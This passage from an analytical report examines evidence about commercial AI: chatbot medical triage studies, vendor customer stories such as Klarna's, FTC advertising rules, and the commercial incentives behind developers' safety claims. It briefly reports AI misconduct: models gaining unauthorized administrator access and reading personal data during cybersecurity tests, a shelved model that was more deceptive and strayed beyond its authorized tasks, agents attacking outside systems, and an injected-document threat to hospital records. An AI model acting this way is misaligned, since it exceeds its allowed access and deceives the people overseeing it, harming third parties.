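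The study also found that the banner directing people to a suicide crisis line appeared for only four of 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal lab results. This inconsistency makes the banner an unreliable safeguard, whatever the correct error rate for asthma is.

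In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) questioned the 52% figure, noting that the test made the chatbot pick a letter and forbade it to ask questions, unlike a normal conversation. In their own version of the asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in four of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words.

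They then gave the original 60 descriptions to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the four emergency descriptions, the models underestimated the urgency 17% of the time with the original prompt. With free-text answers, the rate rose to 50%, the opposite of what one would expect from the GPT-5.2 result. In all of these errors, the model recommended seeing a doctor the same day, which the graders recorded as "within 24–48 hours" because the scale had no closer option.

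The 52% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the product fails. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, and did not examine the crisis banner, so their work doesn't show that the product was safe.

Other researchers have since tested newer chatbots. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 8% of 50 responses to high-risk breathing problems, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases. These studies used different cases from the Mount Sinai test, so they can't show how much the models have improved. They also tested general chatbots, not ChatGPT Health with a patient's records connected.

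### OpenAI's newer evidence

OpenAI replaced the models behind its health answers during 2026. It opened the consumer product to adults across the United States on July 23, with GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ones. No outside test of this version seems to have appeared yet, so the best evidence on it comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test in which physicians answered health questions in writing, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians evaluated 3,500 responses, rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physicians' answers, and found that the model missed fewer warning signs. This is a demanding comparison for written answers, and the result is a sign of progress. But OpenAI chose the questions and criteria, and the raters judged what the chatbot wrote, not what patients did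 after reading it, which is the step where the Oxford trial found large losses.

OpenAI went further at the July launch and described its AI as "better than clinician level," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants your medical records*. A buyer could take this to mean that the chatbot gives better care than a doctor, which the published comparison did not test. Days before the launch, a Florida pastor sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care for a near-fatal blood clot in the lung. He also accuses the company of practicing medicine without a license, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). A single disputed case can't show how often such harm occurs.

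In November, OpenAI introduced agents that use a hospital's own software by clicking and typing. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, reported that reviewers rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model clinically safe in 99% of 325 tasks, such as drafting replies to patients, which leaves about three unsafe results. At the same rate, a hospital system with 10,000 such tasks a month could expect about 100 unsafe results, though clinicians would have a chance to catch them because the agent left its drafts unsent. OpenAI also ran the model at maximum reasoning effort, and a hospital that chose a cheaper setting might get worse results.

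### What OpenAI asks health regulators to do

In April, OpenAI published its full list of requests in *Keeping Patients First* (2026). The table lists the main requests and how each would help the company.

| Request | Benefit to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Stop all health providers, including labs and pharmacies, from blocking patients' access to their data; make data from wearables and appointments portable too | Users could connect more of their information to ChatGPT |
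| Forbid AI to pose as a licensed clinician, but do not make clinicians repeatedly disclose their own use of AI | Fewer obstacles to use in hospitals |
| Create "sandboxes," supervised trials of limited length in which states relax some rules | Earlier use in patient care |
| Let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review general-purpose medical AI without evidence on every condition | A much cheaper review |
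| Preserve the legal exemption for some software that helps clinicians make decisions | No device review for some products |

In STAT's *OpenAI wants to ‘have their cake and eat it too’*, experts said the proposals were somewhat reasonable but disproportionately benefited the company. Both judgments seem fair. Patients have good reasons to want their own records. The proposals would also let regulators stop a dangerous sandbox trial and have governments publish the results of AI pilots. But the blueprint puts stories from OpenAI's clients next to its requests, so the same hospital pilot can be both advertising and an argument for changing the law.

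The request about FDA evidence is the hardest to judge. People can ask a chatbot about any illness, so a separate study of each one would be impractical. But the Mount Sinai researchers found that one system recognized strokes reliably but often underestimated asthma. If the FDA had tested it on a sample of conditions that left out asthma, it could have missed the problem. A sample would have to include emergencies that are hard to recognize as well as the classic ones.

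OpenAI's label "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" also matters because the FDA decides whether software is a medical device partly by its intended use. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* argues that a company's own statement of intended use is not enough to escape regulation. OpenAI says that physicians helped shape "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician," which is close to triage. The FDA has loosened its approach, however. According to the STAT opinion article *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026), guidance from January could let many tools that suggest diagnoses reach clinics without FDA review.

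### Schools and universities

In education, developers put more emphasis on training and access. In July 2025, the American Federation of Teachers, a large union, announced a $23 million academy with funding from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers to use AI over five years. Earlier that year, California State University agreed to provide ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities, to more than 460,000 students. OpenAI also added a study mode to ChatGPT that uses questions to guide students through problems.

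These programs promote the expectation that every student and teacher should learn to work with AI. Many students already use it, so teachers need some training, and a union can make sure the training serves teachers. But a course paid for by AI companies is unlikely to teach them when a class would do better without those companies' products.

Independent evidence on learning is mixed. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In a World Bank study in Nigeria, students who attended after-school sessions with a GPT-4 chatbot and a teacher made large gains, but the comparison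 group had no extra sessions, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching. Both studies used a model that is now several generations old.

### Banks

Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Services in July 2025. It connects Claude to the market data analysts already use, and Anthropic promoted it with results on a benchmark from Vals AI, an outside testing company. The message is that analysts should hand routine research to an AI system and check its work.

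An outside benchmark is better evidence than one the vendor wrote. In April 2025, Vals AI published the first results from its test of financial analysts' work. Every model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, though newer models have done better. A bank that wanted to use the same model to answer customers or help decide on loans would need other evidence, such as whether the model treats similar applicants alike.

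### Government offices

In August 2025, the US General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each offer their chatbots to agencies for $1 for a year. Google followed at 47 cents. At these prices an agency can try a product with almost no financial risk, but its staff can also build their routines around the product before the agency has to decide whether the full price is worth paying.

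The offers promote the expectation that every civil servant should have an AI assistant. A low price is not evidence of quality, and there is little independent evidence of it. Britain's Department for Business and Trade evaluated Microsoft's Copilot among its own staff and found time savings on some tasks but no robust evidence of higher productivity.

Developers also work for the military. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Such contracts make frontier models a normal part of defense work, but outsiders can rarely test how well the models do that work because much of it is secret. Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses shows that a contract may not settle what the customer can do with a model.

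### Why a hospital needs more than one kind of test

A frontier developer's general safety tests mostly cover severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. A model could refuse every dangerous request about viruses and still tell someone with a severe asthma attack to wait a day before seeking care. METR's catastrophic-risk reviews would not reveal this problem either.

A high HealthBench score does not show whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, and it may not cover the dangers that matter inside a hospital. An agent that reads incoming documents and has access to patient records might follow malicious instructions hidden in one of them and send the records to a stranger. Security testers could find this weakness, which physicians would not notice when rating the agent's medical advice.

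Neither kind of test measures how a particular hospital's staff and patients will use the product. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before any public release in health care. A hospital could start with a small trial in which clinicians review every answer. It could record how often they correct the AI and how often they miss an error.

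## How much does a customer success story prove?

Before a hospital or bank runs its own trial, its managers have often read about another organization's good results on the vendor's website. In most of these stories, the vendor introduces a well-known client, describes a problem that readers will recognize, gives one striking figure and quotes a pleased executive. OpenAI's *Klarna* describes a Swedish payments company, one of whose problems was slow customer service. It reports that within a month an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, and it quotes Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, who promises "superior experiences for our customers at better prices."

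Readers of such stories usually don't learn about:

- **A comparison group.** Similar customers or workers who did not use the product would show what would have happened anyway.
- **The method of measurement.** A "resolved" question could mean that the customer was satisfied, or only that the customer stopped typing.
- **Failures.** These include wrong answers, abandoned conversations and other clients who canceled.
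- **The length of follow-up.** Early results may fade, or improve as staff learn to use the product.
- **Payment or discounts.** A client may have received a lower price, extra engineering help or some other benefit.

A vendor can leave out all five without making a false statement.

### Klarna's figures from 2024 to 2026

Klarna launched its assistant in early 2024. According to OpenAI, the assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. OpenAI said customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. It also gave an estimate that the assistant would add $40 million to Klarna's 2024 profit, but it did not explain how any of these numbers were calculated.

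Siemiatkowski explained two of them in the CBS News interview *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. Klarna bought its customer service from outside firms and normally needed about 3,000 of their agents. With the assistant, it needed the equivalent of 700 fewer. The $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had expected to pay these firms that year and what it now expected to pay.

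In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality" and that Klarna would invest in human support. Ivanova (2025) called this an apparent turnaround in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*. But the new program then had only two agents, both freelancers, and a Klarna spokesperson said the company was "very much still AI-first."

Klarna's figures for the assistant kept rising. GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) reported in November 2025 Klarna's claim that the assistant could do the work of 853 employees and Siemiatkowski's claim that it had saved the company $60 million. CXM (2025) gave the same two numbers. The $60 million could be a yearly saving or the total since the launch.

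There seem to be no newer figures for the assistant. In 2026 Klarna has instead emphasized company-wide results. Klarna (2026) reports that revenue per employee reached nearly $1.4 million in the first quarter, four times its 2022 level. Klarna's *Q2 2026 Earnings Release* (2026) mentions "AI-enabled productivity gains" and reports a profit of $9 million. In the third quarter, Klarna (2026) reported a loss of $65 million. Neither result is much evidence about a chatbot, because lending, marketing and many other things affect a payments company's profit.

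### What was false, incomplete or never measured

The clearest falsehoods come from people who retold the story. As late as August 2026, a Polish article was headlined *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna fired 700 employees") (Chum, 2026). The customer service agents worked for outside firms, and Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the launch had caused no layoffs at Klarna in the short term. Klarna had cut about 800 jobs in 2022, but he said none of them were customer service jobs.

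In May 2025 Klarna was still paying outside firms for "the few thousand human agents" mentioned in PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, so it is also false that the company replaced all its agents with AI and then had to hire them back.

OpenAI's figures are incomplete, even if they are all true. The assistant took over two-thirds of the chats but reduced the need for agents by only 23% (700 out of 3,000). Part of that gap may be due to agents who answered phone calls or email, but the assistant probably also got the easier questions. According to CX Dive, Siemiatkowski has said that customers often just wanted to know whether they had paid. Gergely Orosz, a software engineer and writer, tested the assistant for *Klarna's AI chatbot* (2024), published in The Pragmatic Engineer. In 15 minutes he could not get it to make anything up, but it passed anything complicated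 to a person.

If the assistant mostly answers easy questions, the drop from 11 minutes to two is hard to interpret. Suppose that two-thirds of the questions were easy, and that human agents took three minutes to answer each easy question and 27 minutes to answer each hard one. These invented numbers give an average of 11 minutes. An assistant that answered only the easy questions, in two minutes each, would save one minute per question, although comparing the two averages suggests a saving of nine. The satisfaction scores have a similar weakness, because customers with difficult problems may have been more likely to ask for a person.

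Even a careful reader can misunderstand a figure published without its method. Orosz assumed that the assistant did the work of 700 agents at any given moment. Since round-the-clock service takes three shifts, he calculated that 2,100 jobs could disappear, three times the reduction that Siemiatkowski described.

The savings are also less certain than they look. Fintech Takes, a newsletter, examined the prospectus that Klarna filed before going public. Klarna's customer service and operations costs fell 16% before the assistant launched, from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, and another 15% after the launch, to $203 million in 2024. If costs would have kept falling anyway, the assistant may have saved much less than $40 million. But the value of purchases through Klarna grew by 27% over those two years, which would normally create more work for customer service. Klarna's agents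 also had an AI helper before the launch, so AI may have contributed to the earlier drop.

Revenue per employee is even less useful for judging the assistant. The outside agents are not Klarna employees, so Klarna could replace them all with AI without changing this number. The company's own workforce also began shrinking before the launch. According to Banking Dive, it fell from 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 to 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024. Klarna credits AI for much of its higher productivity, but Siemiatkowski said in Fortune's *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI* (2024) that the workforce had shrunk mostly through attrition. That would happen at any company that stopped replacing people who leave, whether or not AI could do their work.

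Klarna does not seem to have published any measurement of what would have happened without the assistant. It could have launched the assistant in about half of its 23 markets and compared them with the others for a few months. A comparison with simpler automation would also have been useful. An engineer told Orosz that Citibank had automated 95% of its phone support requests around 2008, long before chatbots like ChatGPT.

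The effect on workers is just as unclear. Siemiatkowski said that the outside agents moved to other clients and nobody lost a job, but only the firms that employed them would have the records to confirm it. He gave no figure for the "lower quality" he mentioned, and he may have meant the chatbot, the outsourced human support or both.

OpenAI's story also leaves out how close the two companies were. Siemiatkowski reached Sam Altman through a common investor and told him he wanted Klarna to be "your favorite guinea pig," according to a Fortune report that Orosz quotes. A favorite client may get more help than an ordinary buyer. Klarna also had a reason to advertise savings from AI, since by late 2024 it was preparing to sell shares.

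### How choosing the best cases changes the average

Even if Klarna had measured everything perfectly, its story would still be subject to the selection effect, which can be very large.

Imagine a vendor with 1,000 customers. On average, the product raises their productivity by 5%, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely results vary) of 20 percentage points. The results follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The vendor publishes stories about the 20 customers with the largest gains, who are the top 2%. All of these numbers are invented, but they make it possible to calculate what readers would see:

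1. On a bell curve, the top 2% starts 2.05 standard deviations above the average. The cutoff is therefore 5 + (2.05 × 20) = 46%.
2. To find the average position of everyone above the cutoff, divide the height of the standard bell curve at that point (0.0484) by the share of customers above it (0.02). The answer is 2.42 standard deviations.
3. The average gain in the 20 stories is therefore 5 + (2.42 × 20) = 53%.

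The published gains are more than ten times the real average. About 400 of the 1,000 customers became less productive, and none of them appear on the website. If the product had no effect on average, the best 20 customers would still report gains of about 48%, so a reader could hardly tell from the published gains whether the product was useful.

Some of the 20 may have done well for reasons unrelated to the product, such as a new manager or a busy season. Publishing more stories would not solve the problem if the vendor chose them all the same way.

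Real vendors also want famous names, and many clients refuse to take part, so the actual distortion could be much smaller than if vendors simply ranked their clients and took the top 2%. To estimate it, a buyer would need results from all the vendor's clients, or from a random sample of them. Surveys can give a rough idea of how often projects disappoint. Ivanova cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, in which only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return. The answers are executives' own judgments from 2025, but they include failed projects as well as successful ones.

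### Studies that include the failures

A randomized trial deals with both the missing comparison and the choice of cases. In 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they already knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI, so neither the programmers nor METR could save the AI for the tasks where it would look best.

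The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though the statistical uncertainty was wide, from 2% to 39%. Before the trial, they predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. If a vendor had interviewed them for a customer story, they could have sincerely said that the product saved them time when it had slowed them down.

METR described a larger follow-up in February 2026, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Neither result was statistically clear, because the uncertainty range for each extended to a 9% slowdown.

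The follow-up also had a selection problem. Some programmers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for that reason. The missing tasks were probably ones where AI helped a lot, so METR thought the true speedup was likely larger than its estimate. Customer stories tend to have the opposite bias because they leave out the worst results. METR considered the data too unreliable to give a precise figure and decided to change the design.

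The Remote Labor Index instead measures whether an AI agent can complete a whole project to a professional standard. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. They gave AI agents the same instructions and files. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. An agent's score is the share of projects that pass, so every failure lowers it.

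When the researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or one project in 40. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Demanding tests can therefore show rapid improvement as well as disappointing results. A buyer who relied on the 2025 score would badly underestimate today's agents, just as METR's first trial provides little evidence about the programming tools of late 2026. The index also does not measure how well an agent deals with an angry customer, and a client who receives unusable work in three projects out of five may spend a lot of time finding out which ones.

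### What US advertising law requires

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Its long-standing policy requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A company that advertises "98% accurate" therefore needs evidence for that number other than a customer's praise.

The FTC's Endorsement Guides explain how the ban applies to testimonials. An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion, and the advertiser must disclose any connection to the endorser, such as a payment, that readers would not expect and that could affect the endorsement's credibility. If readers are likely to think that one customer's result is typical, the advertiser needs evidence that it is. Without that evidence, the advertiser should clearly state what customers can generally expect.

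The imaginary vendor with 1,000 customers might therefore have to print its 5% average next to the 53% gains. It is less clear how this would apply to a story such as Klarna's, because a business reader may not expect a huge payments company's results to be typical. The guides are also not binding, so the FTC would have to prove that a particular advertisement was deceptive. Since October 2024, a separate binding rule has allowed the FTC to seek fines for fake testimonials, but that rule doesn't prohibit a vendor from choosing its happiest real customers.

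The FTC has pursued companies over their AI claims, including DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer." According to the FTC, DoNotPay had not tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. In early 2025 the FTC finalized an order requiring the company to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop making such claims without evidence.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general content, barely better than chance. An order that became final in August 2025 prohibits Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

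FTC orders normally last 20 years, and the commission doesn't seem to have lifted either of these. But it can set aside an order early, as it did in December 2025 with its order against Rytr, a writing service it had accused of helping users produce fake reviews.

These cases involved small companies that made specific claims the FTC could check. A frontier developer's customer stories are harder to challenge because a phrase like "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents" has no standard definition and the client holds most of the data.

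### What a buyer can learn from a story

A story can still be good evidence that something is possible, since one real case is enough to show that, even if the vendor picked it. Klarna was a strong counterexample for anyone who doubted in 2024 that a chatbot could handle most of a large company's customer service chats. Its assistant also worked in more than 35 languages, and Orosz, a native Hungarian speaker, found its Hungarian grammar as good as a person's.

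Buyers go wrong when they treat a possible result as the expected one. *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, a podcast page from Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that invested in Klarna, reports that every company the firm talked to wanted to know, "How do we get the Klarna customer support thing?" Whether those companies would get similar results depends partly on what their customers ask. A company might if its customers mostly want to know whether a payment went through, but probably would not if they mostly dispute complicated bills.

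Klarna's story is useful for deciding what to measure. Repeat inquiries are a better measure than the number of conversations, because a chatbot that gives useless answers can have more conversations as customers come back. A buyer could sort recent questions by difficulty, send a random half of each group to the chatbot and count how many customers return with the same problem within a month. It should count customers who ask for a person in the chatbot's results. Otherwise, hard questions would shift to the human agents' results and make the chatbot look better than it is.

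## How do commercial incentives shape what developers say?

A vendor that publishes a flattering customer story wants to sell its product. It is harder to tell what a developer gains from its statements about danger and regulation, because weak rules, strict rules and a reputation for caution can all be profitable.

### What is at stake

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, raising $81.3 billion in the largest IPO in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). At that valuation, if an executive's remark moves the share price by 1%, the company's value changes by $15 billion.

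Before the sale, Anthropic had to file a registration statement, including a prospectus for investors, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It added its third-quarter results on November 2. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that revenue had reached $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but computing costs contributed to an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company is counting on much more growth. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) points out that customers can cut their usage quickly, while some contracts require Anthropic to make minimum payments regardless of demand.

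In the same period, OpenAI's quarterly revenue reached $10 billion for the first time. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in November the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any stock-market listing until 2027. Its operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) also reports that OpenAI introduced advertising in February, although Sam Altman had called ads in a chatbot "unsettling" and promised to use them only as a last resort.

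Anthropic's corporate structure gives it some protection from investors who want faster releases. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. But Anthropic still has to pay for its computing, and the duty to balance interests doesn't specify how much revenue it should give up for safety.

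### What Anthropic told investors about safety

The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic warns there that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) lists more specific warnings. Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. The models are also getting better at hiding their objectives, which could make their alignment harder to measure. Anthropic doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst incidents.

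Anthropic also treats its safety positions as a business risk. In February, it refused to allow the Pentagon unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warns that the dispute could harm its reputation however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the company fears investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts because of its public positions. Anthropic nevertheless expects to keep speaking out and backing political groups.

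Other AI companies describe reputational risks too. SpaceX, which offers the Grok chatbot, told investors that Grok's brashness and its ability to create exploitative images might drive away users or advertisers, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*.

Commentators disagree about how frank Anthropic was in its IPO filing. Mills calls it unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers risks to investors at length but risks to everyone else only briefly, and calls for a second prospectus.

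The length of the risk section is weak evidence either way, because shareholders can sue a company that hid a serious risk, while a company loses little by listing one that never materializes. Specific admissions are more informative. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and then read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own, but the incidents still reflect poorly on its products.

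### Weaker rules save money

If a law requires an outside evaluation before release, the developer has to pay the evaluator and may lose sales while it waits. The lost sales can easily exceed the evaluator's fee. Anthropic's revenue was about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. If a new model would raise that by 5%, each month of delay would cost the company about $280 million in revenue.

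Every developer has a commercial reason to care about who can block a release, for how long and on what evidence. Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which would have made blocking very difficult, fits this incentive, as do OpenAI's calls for government testing that leave out any power to block. But a developer may also oppose a rule because it would cost a lot and protect nobody, so a preference for weaker rules can serve both the company and the public.

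### Strict rules can burden rivals more

Stigler's theory holds that established firms welcome rules that keep out competitors, and *Law Proofing the Future* applies it to technology companies. A few large companies can gain a great deal from a badly designed rule and will lobby hard for it, while its cost to each member of the public is too small to provoke much resistance.

The AI market may be especially vulnerable. A frontier model is very expensive to train but cheap to provide to one more customer, so large companies can spread the training cost over more sales. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the best models therefore tends toward monopoly, and warn that leading companies could use "strategic lobbying" to keep newcomers out.

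Suppose a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year for staff, tests and audits. The table shows this cost as a share of annual revenue, with and without an exemption for companies with revenue of $500 million or less. The two largest revenue figures are OpenAI's and Anthropic's third-quarter revenues multiplied by four.

| Annual revenue | Cost without an exemption | Cost with an exemption |
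|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0 |
| $500 million | 2% | 0 |
| $1 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $40 billion (OpenAI) | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| $68 billion (Anthropic) | about 0.015% | about 0.015% |

Without the exemption, the law would cost the $500 million company 136 times the share of revenue it would cost Anthropic, so Anthropic might gain from the law even though it also has to pay. With the exemption, the small companies pay nothing. Anthropic would still have a slight advantage over OpenAI, but a difference of 0.01% of revenue would not decide who wins the market.

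The size thresholds in Anthropic's June framework would work much the same way. Anthropic also supported the exemptions for startups and smaller companies in California's SB 53 when it endorsed the bill in 2025.

Size thresholds don't remove the problem entirely. A company just above the threshold pays a much larger share than the leaders, and one just below it has a reason to stop growing. If a newcomer can't find enough qualified safety staff, that may also be a bigger burden than the money. But real compliance costs may rise with the number of models and users, which would make the law less unequal than in the example.

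### A reputation for safety can pay

A bank choosing between two similar models may prefer the one from the company known for caution. Such a reputation can also attract staff. The State of AI reports that a researcher named Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for caution, and later described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Lawmakers may also be more willing to read a draft bill from a company they consider responsible.

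How much this is worth is unclear. Anthropic's revenue has grown enormously, but customers who care only about its popular coding tools would produce the same growth. Officials' trust is even less certain, because positions that please one official can anger another. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models by June.

Together, these incentives could explain almost any policy position. Critics can say that a company is trying to save money if it wants weak rules, and that it is trying to hurt rivals or improve its image if it wants strict ones. An accusation of self-interest is informative only if it predicts details that an honest motive would not. A company that wanted to crush startups would oppose exemptions for them, which counts against that motive in Anthropic's case. A company that wanted to look strict while keeping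 control of its releases would call for blocking powers in public but weaken them in the legal text, which is much closer to what Anthropic did in 2026.

### When caution is hard to fake

Economists call an action a costly signal if someone who only wanted to make a good impression would lose more than they gained by taking it. A safety claim is more credible when an insincere company would not benefit from making it.

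Suppose that delaying a model would cost a developer $300 million in lost sales but improve its reputation by $100 million. A company that cares only about profit would release the model, because delaying would lose it $200 million overall. A company that also values preventing the possible harm at $400 million would delay. Outsiders could therefore tell the two companies apart by whether they delayed. If the reputational gain were $350 million instead, both would delay, and outsiders would learn nothing about their motives.

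In general, an action is good evidence of a company's sincerity only if it costs more than the commercial benefit it brings, but little enough that a sincere company would accept the cost. The company must also have expected that cost. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms turned out to be very expensive, but it is weaker evidence of sincerity if the company didn't foresee the government's reaction.

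In his reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Dario Amodei conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each of the costly safety decisions he had cited in Anthropic's defense. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial and didn't think any of the decisions were schemes. But he suspected that other considerations had forced the company to make several of them, which would mean those were less of a sacrifice than they looked.

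### OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

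If OpenAI was sincere, it gave up sales of a finished product because the model failed the company's own safety standards, even though it was losing more than $3 billion a month and competing with Anthropic for business customers.

The commercial explanation for the delay is that the model was a bad product. Businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions, and OpenAI had already been embarrassed when its agents attacked outside computer systems. It could have lost customers and faced lawsuits if it had released the model. The delay was also fairly short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

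Both readings fit the known facts. Whatever the motive, the decision is good evidence that failing an alignment test can stop a release at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would withhold a model that customers loved and that endangered only people other than those customers. A model that followed every instruction, including instructions to help build a weapon, would be a better test of that.

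### Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave that kind of danger as its reason for restricting Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *AI, at a Crossroads*, the model had found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic judged it too dangerous to release to the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organizations access so they could secure their software. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

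One reading is that Anthropic was sincere and gave up about two months of general sales so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. A model that is good at hacking, unlike a deceptive agent, may work perfectly for its buyer, so the restriction protected outsiders more than customers.

Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for restricting Mythos. Its announcement publicly presented the model as extraordinarily capable, and some observers called it overhyped. Giving selected organizations access may also have helped Anthropic build relationships with valuable clients. The company has told investors that it once underestimated how much computing it would need. If it lacked the computing to serve Mythos to everyone in April, it lost little by restricting access. There is no public evidence that this was the reason.

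Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter, while Mythos was restricted for most of the period. The restriction didn't ruin the business, but revenue might have grown faster without it.

There is better evidence on whether the danger was real. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic therefore had good reason to be cautious, even if the announcement was also excellent publicity.

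A delay that a company kept private would reveal more about its motives than a publicized one, because the company would get no attention for it. But outsiders would need internal records to learn of it.

### Is the talk of danger marketing?

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). *The State of AI* makes a more commercial version of the charge, arguing that talk of existential risk had little downside for Anthropic for five years and helped it stand out as the safety-conscious lab.

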